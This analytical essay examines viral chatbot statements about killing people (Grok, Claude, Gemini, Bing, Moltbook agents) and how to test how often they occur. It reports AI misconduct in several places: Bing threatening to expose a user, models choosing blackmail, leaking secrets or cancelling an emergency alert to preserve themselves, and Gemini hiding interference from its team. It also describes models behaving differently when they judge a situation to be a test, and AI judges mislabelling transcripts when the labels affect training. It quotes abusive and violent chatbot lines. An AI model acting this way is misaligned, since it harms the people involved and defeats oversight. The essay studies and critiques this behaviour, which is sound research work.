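Grok's replies of December 2025 are hard to judge without the full thread or a count of its answers. Other chatbots have produced widely shared statements about killing people, and some of those cases are better documented. The cases differ most in what the user wrote beforehand. In three cases from 2026, the user pushed the chatbot toward the statement, whereas Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing turned hostile with little or no encouragement. It is doubtful whether AI wrote all the posts on the forum Moltbook.

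### Users who pushed for a yes

On 14 September 2026, an X user asked Grok whether AIs were going to kill everyone. Grok said no, adding that it had no desire or plan to kill anyone and that its purpose worked better with a thriving humanity. The user then told it to play devil's advocate against its own response and to be "super harsh". Grok replied that AIs would wipe people out deliberately. When the user asked for more harshness, it called humans "walking fertilizer" and said it would burn their cities. When the user asked how, it produced a three-phase plan. Nautilus quotes the replies in order, so readers can see what prompted each one.

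A devil's advocate argues a side without necessarily holding it, and the opposite of "no" here is some kind of "yes", so the speech was requested role-play and doesn't contradict the first answer. Still, Grok could have argued that its first answer underrated the risk of accidents, or labelled the speech as an exercise, and it did neither. The exchange is decent evidence of how readily Grok writes abuse on request, but very weak evidence of what it endorses.

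Mark Vos, an Australian cybersecurity expert, relied on persistence. The News International's *AI chatbot would kill to survive* reports that he spent more than 15 hours testing Jarvis, an assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus. His own account, Cyber Impact's *I Would Kill a Human Being to Exist*, includes the decisive exchange. Vos asked whether Jarvis would kill someone to preserve itself, and it replied that it didn't think so but had been wrong about its limits before. Vos then suggested that the answer was yes and asked whether Jarvis was "in masking mode again". Jarvis agreed that the answer was yes, said so out loud when he told it to, and went on to describe ways of killing someone.

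The second question supplied the answer and made any other answer look dishonest, since another "no" would have counted as more masking. The word "again" refers to something earlier in the conversation that isn't in the published excerpts. This looks like ordinary sycophancy after a very long build-up.

Vos then asked Jarvis to shut down, expecting resistance, and it complied immediately. After a restart, he pointed out that this didn't fit its statement that it would kill to stay in existence. Jarvis suggested that the statement had been "words produced under conversational pressure". When he threatened to end it permanently, it made no attempt to harm him.

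The retraction is not necessarily more truthful than the confession, because both came after Vos had indicated what he thought. The shutdown is more informative because it was an action, but a system that goes along with its user would also go along with a request to stop. Jarvis also did not always comply. Vos's speaker site lists an April 2026 article in The Australian about the same assistant refusing shutdown commands.

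Vos acknowledges that his test did not establish whether Jarvis would act on its words. Cyber Impact sells adversarial testing, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise alarming results, and readers have only the excerpts. Some coverage went further than the excerpts. SlashGear's *AI Says It'll Kill To Survive* opens with an AI that "seemed inclined to wipe out humanity", although Jarvis had described killing one person who threatened its existence.

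The screenshots Katie Miller posted on X in March 2026 of her conversation with Claude give even less context. Her question begins "So I'll ask you again", so Claude had probably answered it at least once already, in a reply readers can't see. She asked whether Claude would kill her if it wanted a physical body, she stood in the way and killing her was possible. Claude replied that "logically" it probably would, if it was truly rational and goal-oriented. Miller then demanded a yes or a no without explanation, and Claude answered "Yes". Sengupta quotes both replies in *Elon Musk thinks X user's 'concerning conversation' with Claude AI is 'troubling'*.

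The demand for a one-word answer removed the conditions in Claude's first reply, and Miller's summary left them out too. She wrote that Claude would kill her if she stood in the way of it becoming a physical being, but didn't mention that wanting a body was her own premise. Claude's answer was still poor. A rational agent can want a body and want even more not to kill anyone, so Claude was wrong to say that killing followed logically. It could also have rejected the premise. According to NDTV (2026), Musk reshared the post on 27 March with the single word "Troubling". His company xAI competes with Anthropic.

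### Hostility that nobody requested

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults. One reply, unrelated to the homework, addressed him as "human", called him a burden on society and ended with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reproduces the message, which was aimed at one person ("You and only you") and did not call for killing anyone else.

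This case has the best record of the six. Reddy's sibling posted screenshots and a link to the saved conversation on Reddit, so other people could read the 20 or so earlier prompts. In *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, Morales found nothing in those prompts about death or the user's worth. Reddy told CBS News that he had asked how to prevent elder abuse, and that he had used Gemini several times before without trouble.

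One reader commented under Morales's article that Gemini seemed to have produced an example of abuse towards an old person and left out the quotation marks. That would fit the subject of the homework, but it is only a guess. The same reader pointed to a claim that the user might have added spoken prompts that don't appear in the text. This is unproven, and Google treated the message as Gemini's own output. Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. The message was clear, but it made no sense in the middle of someone's homework, and Google did not explain why it appeared there.

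Microsoft's Bing chatbot, first released to a limited group of users in February 2023, made threats in many conversations. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, asked it what it knew about him and for its honest opinion of him. It called him "a threat to my security and privacy", according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. BGR reports that he also asked whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him, and it answered that the rules did. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, he asked whose survival it would put first. It answered that it would probably choose its own, and it threatened to expose his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job.

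Von Hagen's questions about rules and survival invited a stark choice, but his question about Bing's opinion of him didn't. Bing's hostility also probably had a source outside the conversation. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reports that he had earlier got Bing to reveal what looked like its confidential instructions, and he had posted them on Twitter. Since Bing could search the web, a question about him could bring those posts into its context. Grok's searches for its own surname later had a similar effect.

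Other users had comparable experiences within days. The roundup *AI #1* collects many of them:

- A user who asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing got into an argument in which Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and told them they had "not been a good user".
- Seth Lazar published a video in which Bing threatened him and then deleted its message.
- An Associated Press reporter had a long conversation in which Bing denied its past mistakes, grew increasingly hostile and compared the reporter to Hitler.
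- A New York Times reporter asked Bing to describe its "shadow self", a term from Carl Jung for the hidden side of a personality, and then asked which destructive acts might satisfy it. Bing listed several, including hacking and spreading misinformation.

In the last of these, the user invited Bing to write a villain, and it did. The user who asked about cinema times had made no such request. In a conversation about a translation from Russian, Bing described itself in the opposite way and wrote that it was not violent or psychotic and only wanted to help.

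Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave two explanations. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also tended to reflect the tone of the user's messages, but according to Microsoft this took "a lot of prompting", so most people wouldn't encounter it. These explanations fit the Associated Press conversation fairly well. They fit von Hagen's case less well, since the reports mention only a few questions, although the screenshots may not show everything he asked. Mirroring also doesn't explain the quarrel about the date, unless correcting a chatbot counts as hostile. After a user tried to convince Bing of the right date, it told them to admit they were wrong and apologise (Fortune, 2023). *AI #1* quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, calling it "disingenuous" to suggest that Bing's failures were only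 a matter of tone.

Gemini's message also came after about 20 prompts, which would be within Microsoft's range for long sessions. But the length may be a coincidence, because Lu and colleagues found that practical requests tend to keep a model close to its default persona.

### Who wrote the Moltbook manifestos?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where officially only AI agents could post, opened in late January 2026. One post, titled "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge", spread widely on other sites. In it, an agent named Evil called humans a failure and announced the end of their age. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* (2026) reports that the post received tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and that another agent mocked it.

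Many agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a program that prompts a language model every few hours to read the forum and perhaps post something. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that each agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. A language model can therefore write a post that expresses a character a person designed. For example, an owner who describes a villain in those files can get a manifesto without typing it.

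People could have written some of the viral posts attributed to AI agents. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the site's 1.5 million agents. Wiz also found the main database open, so an intruder could impersonate agents and rewrite their posts. Fortune (2026) notes that no one could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, traced several of the most viral screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on Moltbook.

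Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, which also describes Stewart's findings, made the most detailed attempt to separate people's influence from the agents' own activity. The method uses the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will do so at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

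Suppose one agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, so the CoV is about 0.18. Another agent's gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. The average is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.8 hours, so the CoV is about 1.4. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

| CoV | Li's reading | Share of the accounts that Li could classify |
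|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These percentages are shares of accounts, not posts, and cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, about 18% of those in the data. An irregular schedule can be a sign that a person steered the agent, but it doesn't show whether they wrote the text, suggested the subject or just woke the agent early. A regular schedule doesn't rule out human influence, because the owner's files shape every post.

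Li's evidence about the manifestos themselves is weaker than the overall figures suggest. The earliest anti-human post in the data came from an account with a CoV of 0.88, in the unclear range. Li still attributes such posts to people because they became rarer after Moltbook shut down at the start of February and reset every agent's login key. Their share of posts fell from 0.43% before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, a roughly sevenfold drop and the largest for any of the six viral themes Li tracked. Li infers that people had been keeping the theme going and that it faded when they had to set up their access again.

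But Li also found that accounts with irregular timing came back first after the shutdown, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. If people were behind the manifestos and returned early, the manifestos should have returned with them. Elsewhere, Li contradicts this finding by writing that the scheduled agents resumed before the human operators did. The conflict matters because the shutdown is Li's main evidence that the timing method works. The theme may also have faded because the joke got old. Li acknowledges having no posts with known authors to test the method on.

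*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) describes most Moltbook agents as autonomous, with only some receiving occasional guidance from people. This conflicts with Li's percentages less than it seems to, because the paper describes how agents operate, while Li classified them by how regularly they post. An agent can run on a schedule and still have a murderous personality that its owner wrote.

The evidence supports the claim that people influenced much of what happened on Moltbook, but it doesn't show how many of the anti-human posts they wrote or ordered. Some would probably have appeared anyway. Tech Brew (2026) points out that people have written so many stories about robot uprisings that any forum of language models would probably produce a manifesto about destroying humanity. Such posts were rare even at their peak, at about one in 230. People shared them because they were frightening,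 and few would have shared the rest.

### What the retests left out

The Hindustan Times responded to Miller's screenshots by asking Claude, Grok, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT whether they would ever kill a human to achieve a physical body. Sengupta reports that all five firmly refused. This is useful evidence that chatbots, including Claude, can answer no when asked directly, but it is much weaker evidence about Miller's conversation. Sengupta mentions no earlier turns before the newspaper's question, and the question did not ask the chatbots to suppose that they already wanted a body. Sengupta also doesn't give the model versions or the number of runs.

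After Vos's test, a SlashGear writer tried something similar, asking Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's version 3.1 whether they would kill a human to preserve themselves. Both answered no. The writer doesn't mention testing Claude, the model Jarvis ran on. Models that had been modified to remove their refusals answered yes to the same question, in one case "without hesitation". This suggests that safety training strongly affects the answer, though the models differed in other ways too.

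Neither outlet repeated the conversation that had produced the alarming reply. Gemini's would have been the easiest to repeat because the link contained the 20 prompts. A tester could have sent them to Gemini many times and counted the hostile replies. Neither Morales nor CBS News reports such a test, and after Google changed something, a run of harmless replies would have been hard to interpret. For Bing, independent reports from several users partly make up for the lack of a retest. They show that the hostility happened more than once, but not how often. Microsoft's only figure, that 71% of ratings on Bing's answers were positive, doesn't measure that either.

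The developers responded mainly in cases where the hostility was hardest to blame on the user. Google said it had taken action, and Microsoft limited conversations first to five turns and then to six, according to *AI #1* and Microsoft. This limit could have tested Microsoft's explanation, since threats that depend on long conversations should disappear when conversations are short. But Microsoft also restricted Bing's replies about itself around the same time, and it isn't known to have published counts of threats from before and after. The reports on the Vos and Miller conversations quote no statement from Anthropic, and Nautilus quotes none from xAI.

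None of the six cases contains an uninvited call for humanity's extinction from a clearly identified chatbot. Grok's speech has the most frightening language, but it is also the easiest to explain, because the user most plainly asked for it. Gemini and Bing threatened or insulted individuals. Those messages were much less sweeping than a call for extinction, but they are a more serious product fault, because a student doing homework can't avoid them by asking better questions.

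| Case | Public record | What came before the striking line | Opposite answer elsewhere | Retest | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, September 2026 | Nautilus quotes the replies in order | Instructions to argue against its own "no" and be harsh | Yes, earlier in the same exchange | None reported | None reported |
| Jarvis (Claude Opus), early 2026 | Excerpts that Vos selected | Hours of pressure, then a leading question | Yes, both before and after | Other models only | None reported |
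| Claude, March 2026 | Screenshots of part of a conversation | A repeated question that supplied the motive | Yes, in the Hindustan Times test | A different question; Claude refused | None reported |
| Gemini, November 2024 | A link to the saved conversation | About 20 prompts, mostly about elderly people | No hostility in Reddy's earlier use | None reported | Google called the reply nonsensical and said it had acted |
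| Bing, February 2023 | One full transcript, plus screenshots and press reports | Anything from a cinema query to long provocation | Yes, it denied being violent | No formal test, but several users met similar hostility | Microsoft blamed long sessions and mirrored tone, then limited conversations |
| Moltbook, early 2026 | Public posts of uncertain authorship, and some fake screenshots | Usually unknown; possibly an owner's file or a direct order | Another agent mocked the manifesto | Li's analysis of timing, which is not a retest | None reported on the manifestos |

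## How much should a viral example count, and how could it be tested?

A screenshot of a chatbot endorsing mass killing can lead readers to believe four different things:

1. The chatbot really produced the text.
2. It can produce such text.
3. It does so often.
4. It would act on what it wrote.

A verified example shows that the text is authentic and that the chatbot can produce it, at least in that context. It doesn't show how often the chatbot produces such text or how it would act.

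In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between capability (being able to do something) and propensity (tending to do it). They are criticising research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, but the distinction applies equally well to Grok's posts.

### Rare answers and large numbers

Large language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Suppose one chatbot gives 1 billion replies a day. If each reply had a 1 in 10 million chance of endorsing mass killing, the chatbot would produce about 100 endorsements a day. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would produce about a million. Someone could post a shocking screenshot in either case.

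One viral post is weak evidence that the behaviour is common, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one in every 1,000 such replies goes viral. The rarer behaviour would then produce an average of three viral posts in 30 days, with a 95% chance of at least one. The more common behaviour would almost certainly produce at least one. Seeing a viral post that month should therefore raise the odds that the behaviour is common by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05.

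We can't calculate the endorsement rate even from the 100 endorsements a day, because that number also depends on how many people ask. The rate is 1% if 10,000 people a day ask about mass killing, but 100% if only 100 people ask.

Selection also happens within conversations. A user who regenerates an answer 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one reply of a kind that appears 5% of the time, and can share only that one. Mark Vos spent more than 15 hours with Jarvis before publishing excerpts.

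An example counts for more if nobody selected it. Suppose a reporter decides to ask a chatbot a question once and publish the answer, whatever it is. If the chatbot endorses mass killing, the reporter can rule out endorsement rates below 5% at 95% confidence, because at such rates it would do so less than one time in 20. Similar reports from different users also add evidence, as with Bing in February 2023, but copies of the same screenshot don't.

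### What a refusal proves

Reassuring answers need the same scrutiny. If a chatbot endorses the killing with probability p in each run, the chance of n runs in a row without an endorsement is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of this table shows how much more probable the refusals are if the chatbot almost never endorses the killing than if it does so 15% of the time.

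| Refusals in a row | Highest compatible endorsement rate | Odds in favour of "almost never" over "15% of the time" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 45% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 14% | 26 to 1 |
| 100 | 3% | 11 million to 1 |
| 300 | 1% | More than a billion to 1 |

Twenty refusals are strong evidence against a rate of 15%, but they favour "almost never" over 1% by only 1.2 to 1. Prior beliefs also matter. Someone who initially considered 15% ten times as likely as "almost never" would end up favouring "almost never" by just 2.6 to 1.

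These figures assume independent runs under the same conditions. Twenty requests in one conversation aren't independent, because the earlier refusals are part of the context for the later ones. At temperature 0, twenty runs may be little more than one run repeated. The operator may also change the product during the test.

Gizmodo's single answer to the dilemma is therefore compatible with an endorsement rate of up to 95%. The Hindustan Times got its five refusals from five different chatbots. If it asked each one once, the limit for each chatbot is still 95%, not the 45% that five refusals from one chatbot would give.

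When the number of runs, n, is large, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. A tester would need about 30 million runs, all ending in refusal, to show that a rate is below 1 in 10 million.

### Predicting what a small test misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, propose a cheaper method. It relies on the fact that different questions have different chances of producing a bad reply, and that the riskiest questions in a small test give an idea of how bad the riskiest will be in a much larger set. The method works as follows:

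1. The tester collects questions of one kind, such as 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions.
2. For each question, the tester measures the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This can mean sending the question many times. If the model's token probabilities are available, the tester can calculate the chance of a particular bad reply directly.
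3. The tester takes the ten highest probabilities and fits a curve to them.
4. The curve gives an estimate of the highest probability in a set of, say, 100,000 questions.

The curve has the form

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one question in n reaches or exceeds, and c and k are numbers that the tester fits to the data. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, that factor is two thirds:

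| One question in … | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Elicitation probability it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

A test of 1,000 questions could supply the first two rows, and the formula gives the other two. If the tester had sent each question only once, the test would probably have produced no bad replies and looked reassuring.

Small risks can also add up without any single question being especially risky. The chance of at least one bad reply is

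1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the elicitation probabilities of the questions. If 100,000 questions each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, at least one bad reply is almost certain.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the combinations they tried. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the riskiest ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

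A second experiment was more relevant to endorsement. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many system prompts with different jobs and personalities, then asked it to choose between two actions. One question was whether to make changes that would temporarily shut the model down. On average, the team's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points. But the team cautions that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does with open-ended prompts.

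The method also assumes that people will keep asking the same kinds of questions. That would have been a poor assumption for Grok in late 2025, when users built on each other's successes and looked for increasingly extreme comparisons. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was a factor of 1,000, so a forecast for billions of queries would go far beyond what the team has tested.

### A test for the Grok question

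To measure how often Grok would kill the world's Jews to save Musk's brain, a tester could start by recovering the original context, including the whole thread, the user's profile if Grok reads it, and any published instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues describe two cases that show why context matters. Clever Hans, an early 20th-century horse, seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, but his trainer was unknowingly signalling when to stamp. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. When he reviewed recordings of every interaction, he found that the researchers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. A tester who has only the last question and a chatbot's reply can't detect this kind of prompting.

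The next step is to write several versions of the dilemma.

| Version | What the tester changes |
|---|---|
| Original | Nothing; same thread, same wording and same surface |
| Neutral | The question allows "neither" and doesn't demand a short answer |
| Reversed question | The question asks which to save instead of which to vaporise |
| Reversed order | The Jewish population comes first and Musk's brain second |
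| Another name | Another well-known executive replaces Musk |
| An unknown person | An unnamed stranger replaces Musk |
| Another group | A different group of 16 million people replaces the Jews |

Reversing the order matters because Grok replied that it would vaporise "the latter". If Grok still chose "the latter" after the swap, it would be destroying Musk's brain, and its answer would depend more on the options' position than on who dies.

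The tester should send each version 300 times, each time in a new session with memory off. Sending the versions in random order would spread the effect of any unannounced change to Grok across all of them. The tester should record the date, time, surface and model version for each reply, and use a dated version of the model where xAI offers one. Seven versions make 2,100 replies, far fewer than the roughly one million that Jones and colleagues collected from Claude 3.5 Haiku for one experiment.

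Small samples leave wide margins of error. Lynch and colleagues ran their 2026 agent scenarios 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. One bad result in 20 is compatible with a rate from about 1% to 24%, by the formula they use for their margins. Fifteen in 300 is also 5%, but the range narrows to between 3% and 8%.

Two people should then independently sort each reply into categories chosen in advance, such as "kills the group", "destroys the brain", "declines" and "unclear", without knowing which version produced it. Since most replies will name Musk or the group, someone else should first replace the names with neutral labels. The tester should publish all the counts and how often the two sorters agree.

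Comparing the versions is more informative than any single rate. If Grok killed the group in 60 of 300 runs to save Musk and in six of 300 to save another executive, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Counts of nine and six would be very weak evidence of a difference.

Sending the question 300 times on X would fill a public account with nearly identical posts, which could influence later answers. The developer interface avoids this, but it doesn't reproduce the instructions that xAI uses on X. Since xAI has discontinued Grok 4.1, only the company could run the whole test under the original conditions.

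When the next such post goes viral, a quick test the same day would be more useful than a perfect one months later. If the chatbot endorses mass killing in at least 14% of its answers, even 20 runs would probably produce at least one endorsement.

### What automated auditing adds

Testers may not think of the wording that causes trouble. AI models can help by writing and running the tests. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a free tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates any files or software the scenario needs. The auditor can rewind a conversation and try another approach. A second model, the judge, scores the transcript. A pilot tested 14 models in scenarios based on 111 short instructions.

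Petri is good at finding behaviour nobody has seen before, but its results can't be read as endorsement rates. The auditor searches for bad behaviour, much as X users did with Grok, and Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely meaningful in absolute terms. Early versions of the auditor sometimes asked leading questions or browbeat the model. For example, when testing whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?" Anthropic improved the auditor's instructions but says it is still imperfect.

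A companion tool, *Bloom*, measures how often a known behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A tester specifies the behaviour, and AI models then write scenarios, act them out and score the results from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The team measured four behaviours, including self-preservation, in 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model.

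They also checked whether Bloom could detect behaviour they had planted, by using system prompts to give models ten different quirks. For nine of the quirks, Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one. The tenth was self-promotion, and in the transcripts the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. On 40 transcripts that a person had also scored, the best judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.86.

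Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores were steady for scenarios that nearly always or hardly ever produced the behaviour, but those in between could produce it in one run and not in the next. A viral example from an in-between scenario may therefore fail to reappear in a retest, even if neither the user nor the reporter did anything wrong.

Bloom normally varies its scenarios, but it can also send exactly the same system prompt and question every time, as the Grok test requires. When the scenarios vary, its rates depend partly on which AI plays the user. In tests of one quirk, most AI users produced a gap of about six points between the altered and the ordinary model, but GPT-5 produced a gap of only one. The rates also come from scenarios Bloom wrote, which may be more or less provocative than what real users ask.

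An AI used to sort the replies may mislabel them. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had followed the instruction. The right answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the prompt said that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, and 16.7% of the time when the prompt said that a "yes" would have that effect.

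The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and most judges from other companies made far fewer such errors. A stricter definition reduced Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, though the model then often gave no valid label. An AI judge for the Grok test should therefore have a strict definition, an option to decline and no information about what the labels are for.

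### Does saying predict doing?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. The most direct way to compare the two in a chatbot would be to ask it what it would do in a situation and then put it in that situation with working tools. Most of the evidence comes from separate tests of words and actions.

The best-known tests of how models act are the simulated-office experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, which included the blackmail scenario mentioned earlier. The researchers tested 16 models, varying whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. They also built a more extreme scenario, in which an executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room with too little oxygen. The model could cancel the alert that would bring help,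 although its instructions allowed this only for false alarms.

The table shows how often six of the models took the harmful action in 100 runs of each scenario.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking secrets: goal conflict only | Cancelling the alert: threat and goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% | 90% |
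| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

When the 16 models faced neither a threat nor a goal conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked a document, in a single run. The harmful actions were therefore not random errors.

A model's moral statements were a poor guide to its actions in these tests. Grok 3 Beta described using the executive's affair as "risky and unethical", then argued that it might be the most effective option. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Jarvis showed the opposite mismatch, claiming it would kill to survive but shutting down when Vos asked.

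The percentages don't estimate what would happen in a real office. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and wrote the emails so that the harmful act seemed the only way to protect the model's goal. The researchers acknowledged that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and that real situations usually offer more options (Fortune, 2025).

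The models may also have behaved differently because they recognised a test. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. In 500 runs, it concluded that the situation was a test 64.8% of the time and real 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs it labelled a test and 55.1% of those it labelled real.

This could mean that tests underestimate the danger. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledges. The model also chose the label itself, so it may have been more likely to write "real" in runs already heading towards blackmail.

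### When the scenario changes

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluates models, ran a similar test soon after the blackmail result appeared, before Anthropic had published its full method. The model again received information about an affair and about its own replacement, this time by a version with weaker ethics. Scale used three system prompts that put increasing emphasis on long-term goals and ran each one five times per model.

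Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the user in one of five runs with the strongest prompt and in none of the runs with the other two prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 never did. Even with only five runs, luck can't explain the difference from Anthropic's test. If Gemini 2.5 Pro blackmailed the user 95% of the time, as it did in that test, the chance of no blackmail in five runs would be about 1 in 3 million.

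The scenarios must therefore account for most of the gap. Scale AI points out that Anthropic's prompt ruled out the alternatives, such as appealing to the chief executive. The simulated desktop, which Scale also mentions, can't explain the gap, because Anthropic used it only for its first demonstration and measured the rates with text prompts. Scale also had another model play the user over seven turns, which gave the agent a chance to argue its case first.

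The lower blackmail rate leaves out other bad behavior by Claude Opus 4. With the strongest prompt, it emailed the user's wife in two of the five runs. In one run, it pretended to be the user and confessed to the affair.

Later Claude models have stopped blackmailing in Anthropic's test. Kutasov and colleagues report a perfect score for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. But Lynch and colleagues found other problems when they tested 2026 models from several companies in new scenarios. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment, interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and hid this from the team in 11 of them.

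A model's actions, like its words, can differ from run to run. In one scenario, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to send investors a notice with a misleading figure. It sent the notice in one run and refused in another. In a third, it sent the notice, then found more evidence of fraud and warned the investors not to rely on the notice.

In June 2025, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues now cite one real case. After a man rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution to a software project, the agent published an attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

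### The clip from Sydney

A single word can also distort the results of a careful test. On 11 February 2026, an X user posted a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, speaking at the Sydney Dialogue the year before. She said yes when asked whether Claude had been ready to kill someone. NDTV (2026) reported that Claude had gone "rogue" and been "planning the murder of an engineer".

In the published experiment, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, a scenario Anthropic describes as extremely contrived. McGregor's "yes" was a fair answer for Claude Opus 4, which cancelled the alert in 65% of runs, but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which never did. The answer also left out that the models came from several companies and that DeepSeek R1 cancelled the alert more often than any of the Claude models.

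The clip still had better evidence behind it than Grok's posts about Musk. The researchers had counted the runs, published the scenario and included a control without the goal conflict. Viewers saw none of this, so the clip looked to them like another anecdote.

### Misleading stories or early warnings?

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, believe that research on scheming relies too heavily on anecdotes. They compare it with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but the researchers had not counted how often she produced combinations that made no sense.

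A well-known AI example has similar gaps. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots) by posing as a blind person. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. The full transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't check it for further hints.

They also argue that the story around a test can make ordinary behaviour sound sinister. Nobody worries if a model wavers between the dessert its instructions tell it to recommend and another it learns is better. But when it wavers in the same way between finishing a task and shutting down, people report that AI resists its own shutdown.

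These criticisms apply only partly to the office experiments. Anthropic counted its results and used a control, and Claude Opus 4 still leaked secrets when its goal was swapped for the opposite one. But the researchers also chose scenarios that favoured harm, and Scale's results show how much the rate depends on such choices. The actor comparison also has limits, because an agent with a real email account can do damage while playing a character.

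Lynch and colleagues defend the search for striking cases. They call the cases they found "early warning signs", which give developers something specific to measure and fix before agents get more authority. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can point to risks and worst cases, and that rapid progress sometimes justifies publishing early. But they object to using the severity of a possible harm as a reason to treat weak evidence as strong.

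Developers can take precautions without doing that. A developer may think there is only a 5% chance that a shocking reply reflects a frequent problem and still run a few thousand tests, because the tests cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. What the chatbot produced also matters. If it gives one person working instructions for a chemical weapon, that reply may cause a disaster, so a developer can't wait for a reliable estimate of how often this happens. An endorsement of mass killing is offensive, but the greater danger depends on how often it happens and whether the system would act on it.

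Grok's history supports taking early examples seriously. In a November 2025 reply, it chose to wipe out Slovakia rather than disable Musk's brain. One reply could not show how often Grok would make such a choice, but repeating the question a few hundred times with other populations in place of Slovakia might well have revealed the answer about Jews before an X user did.
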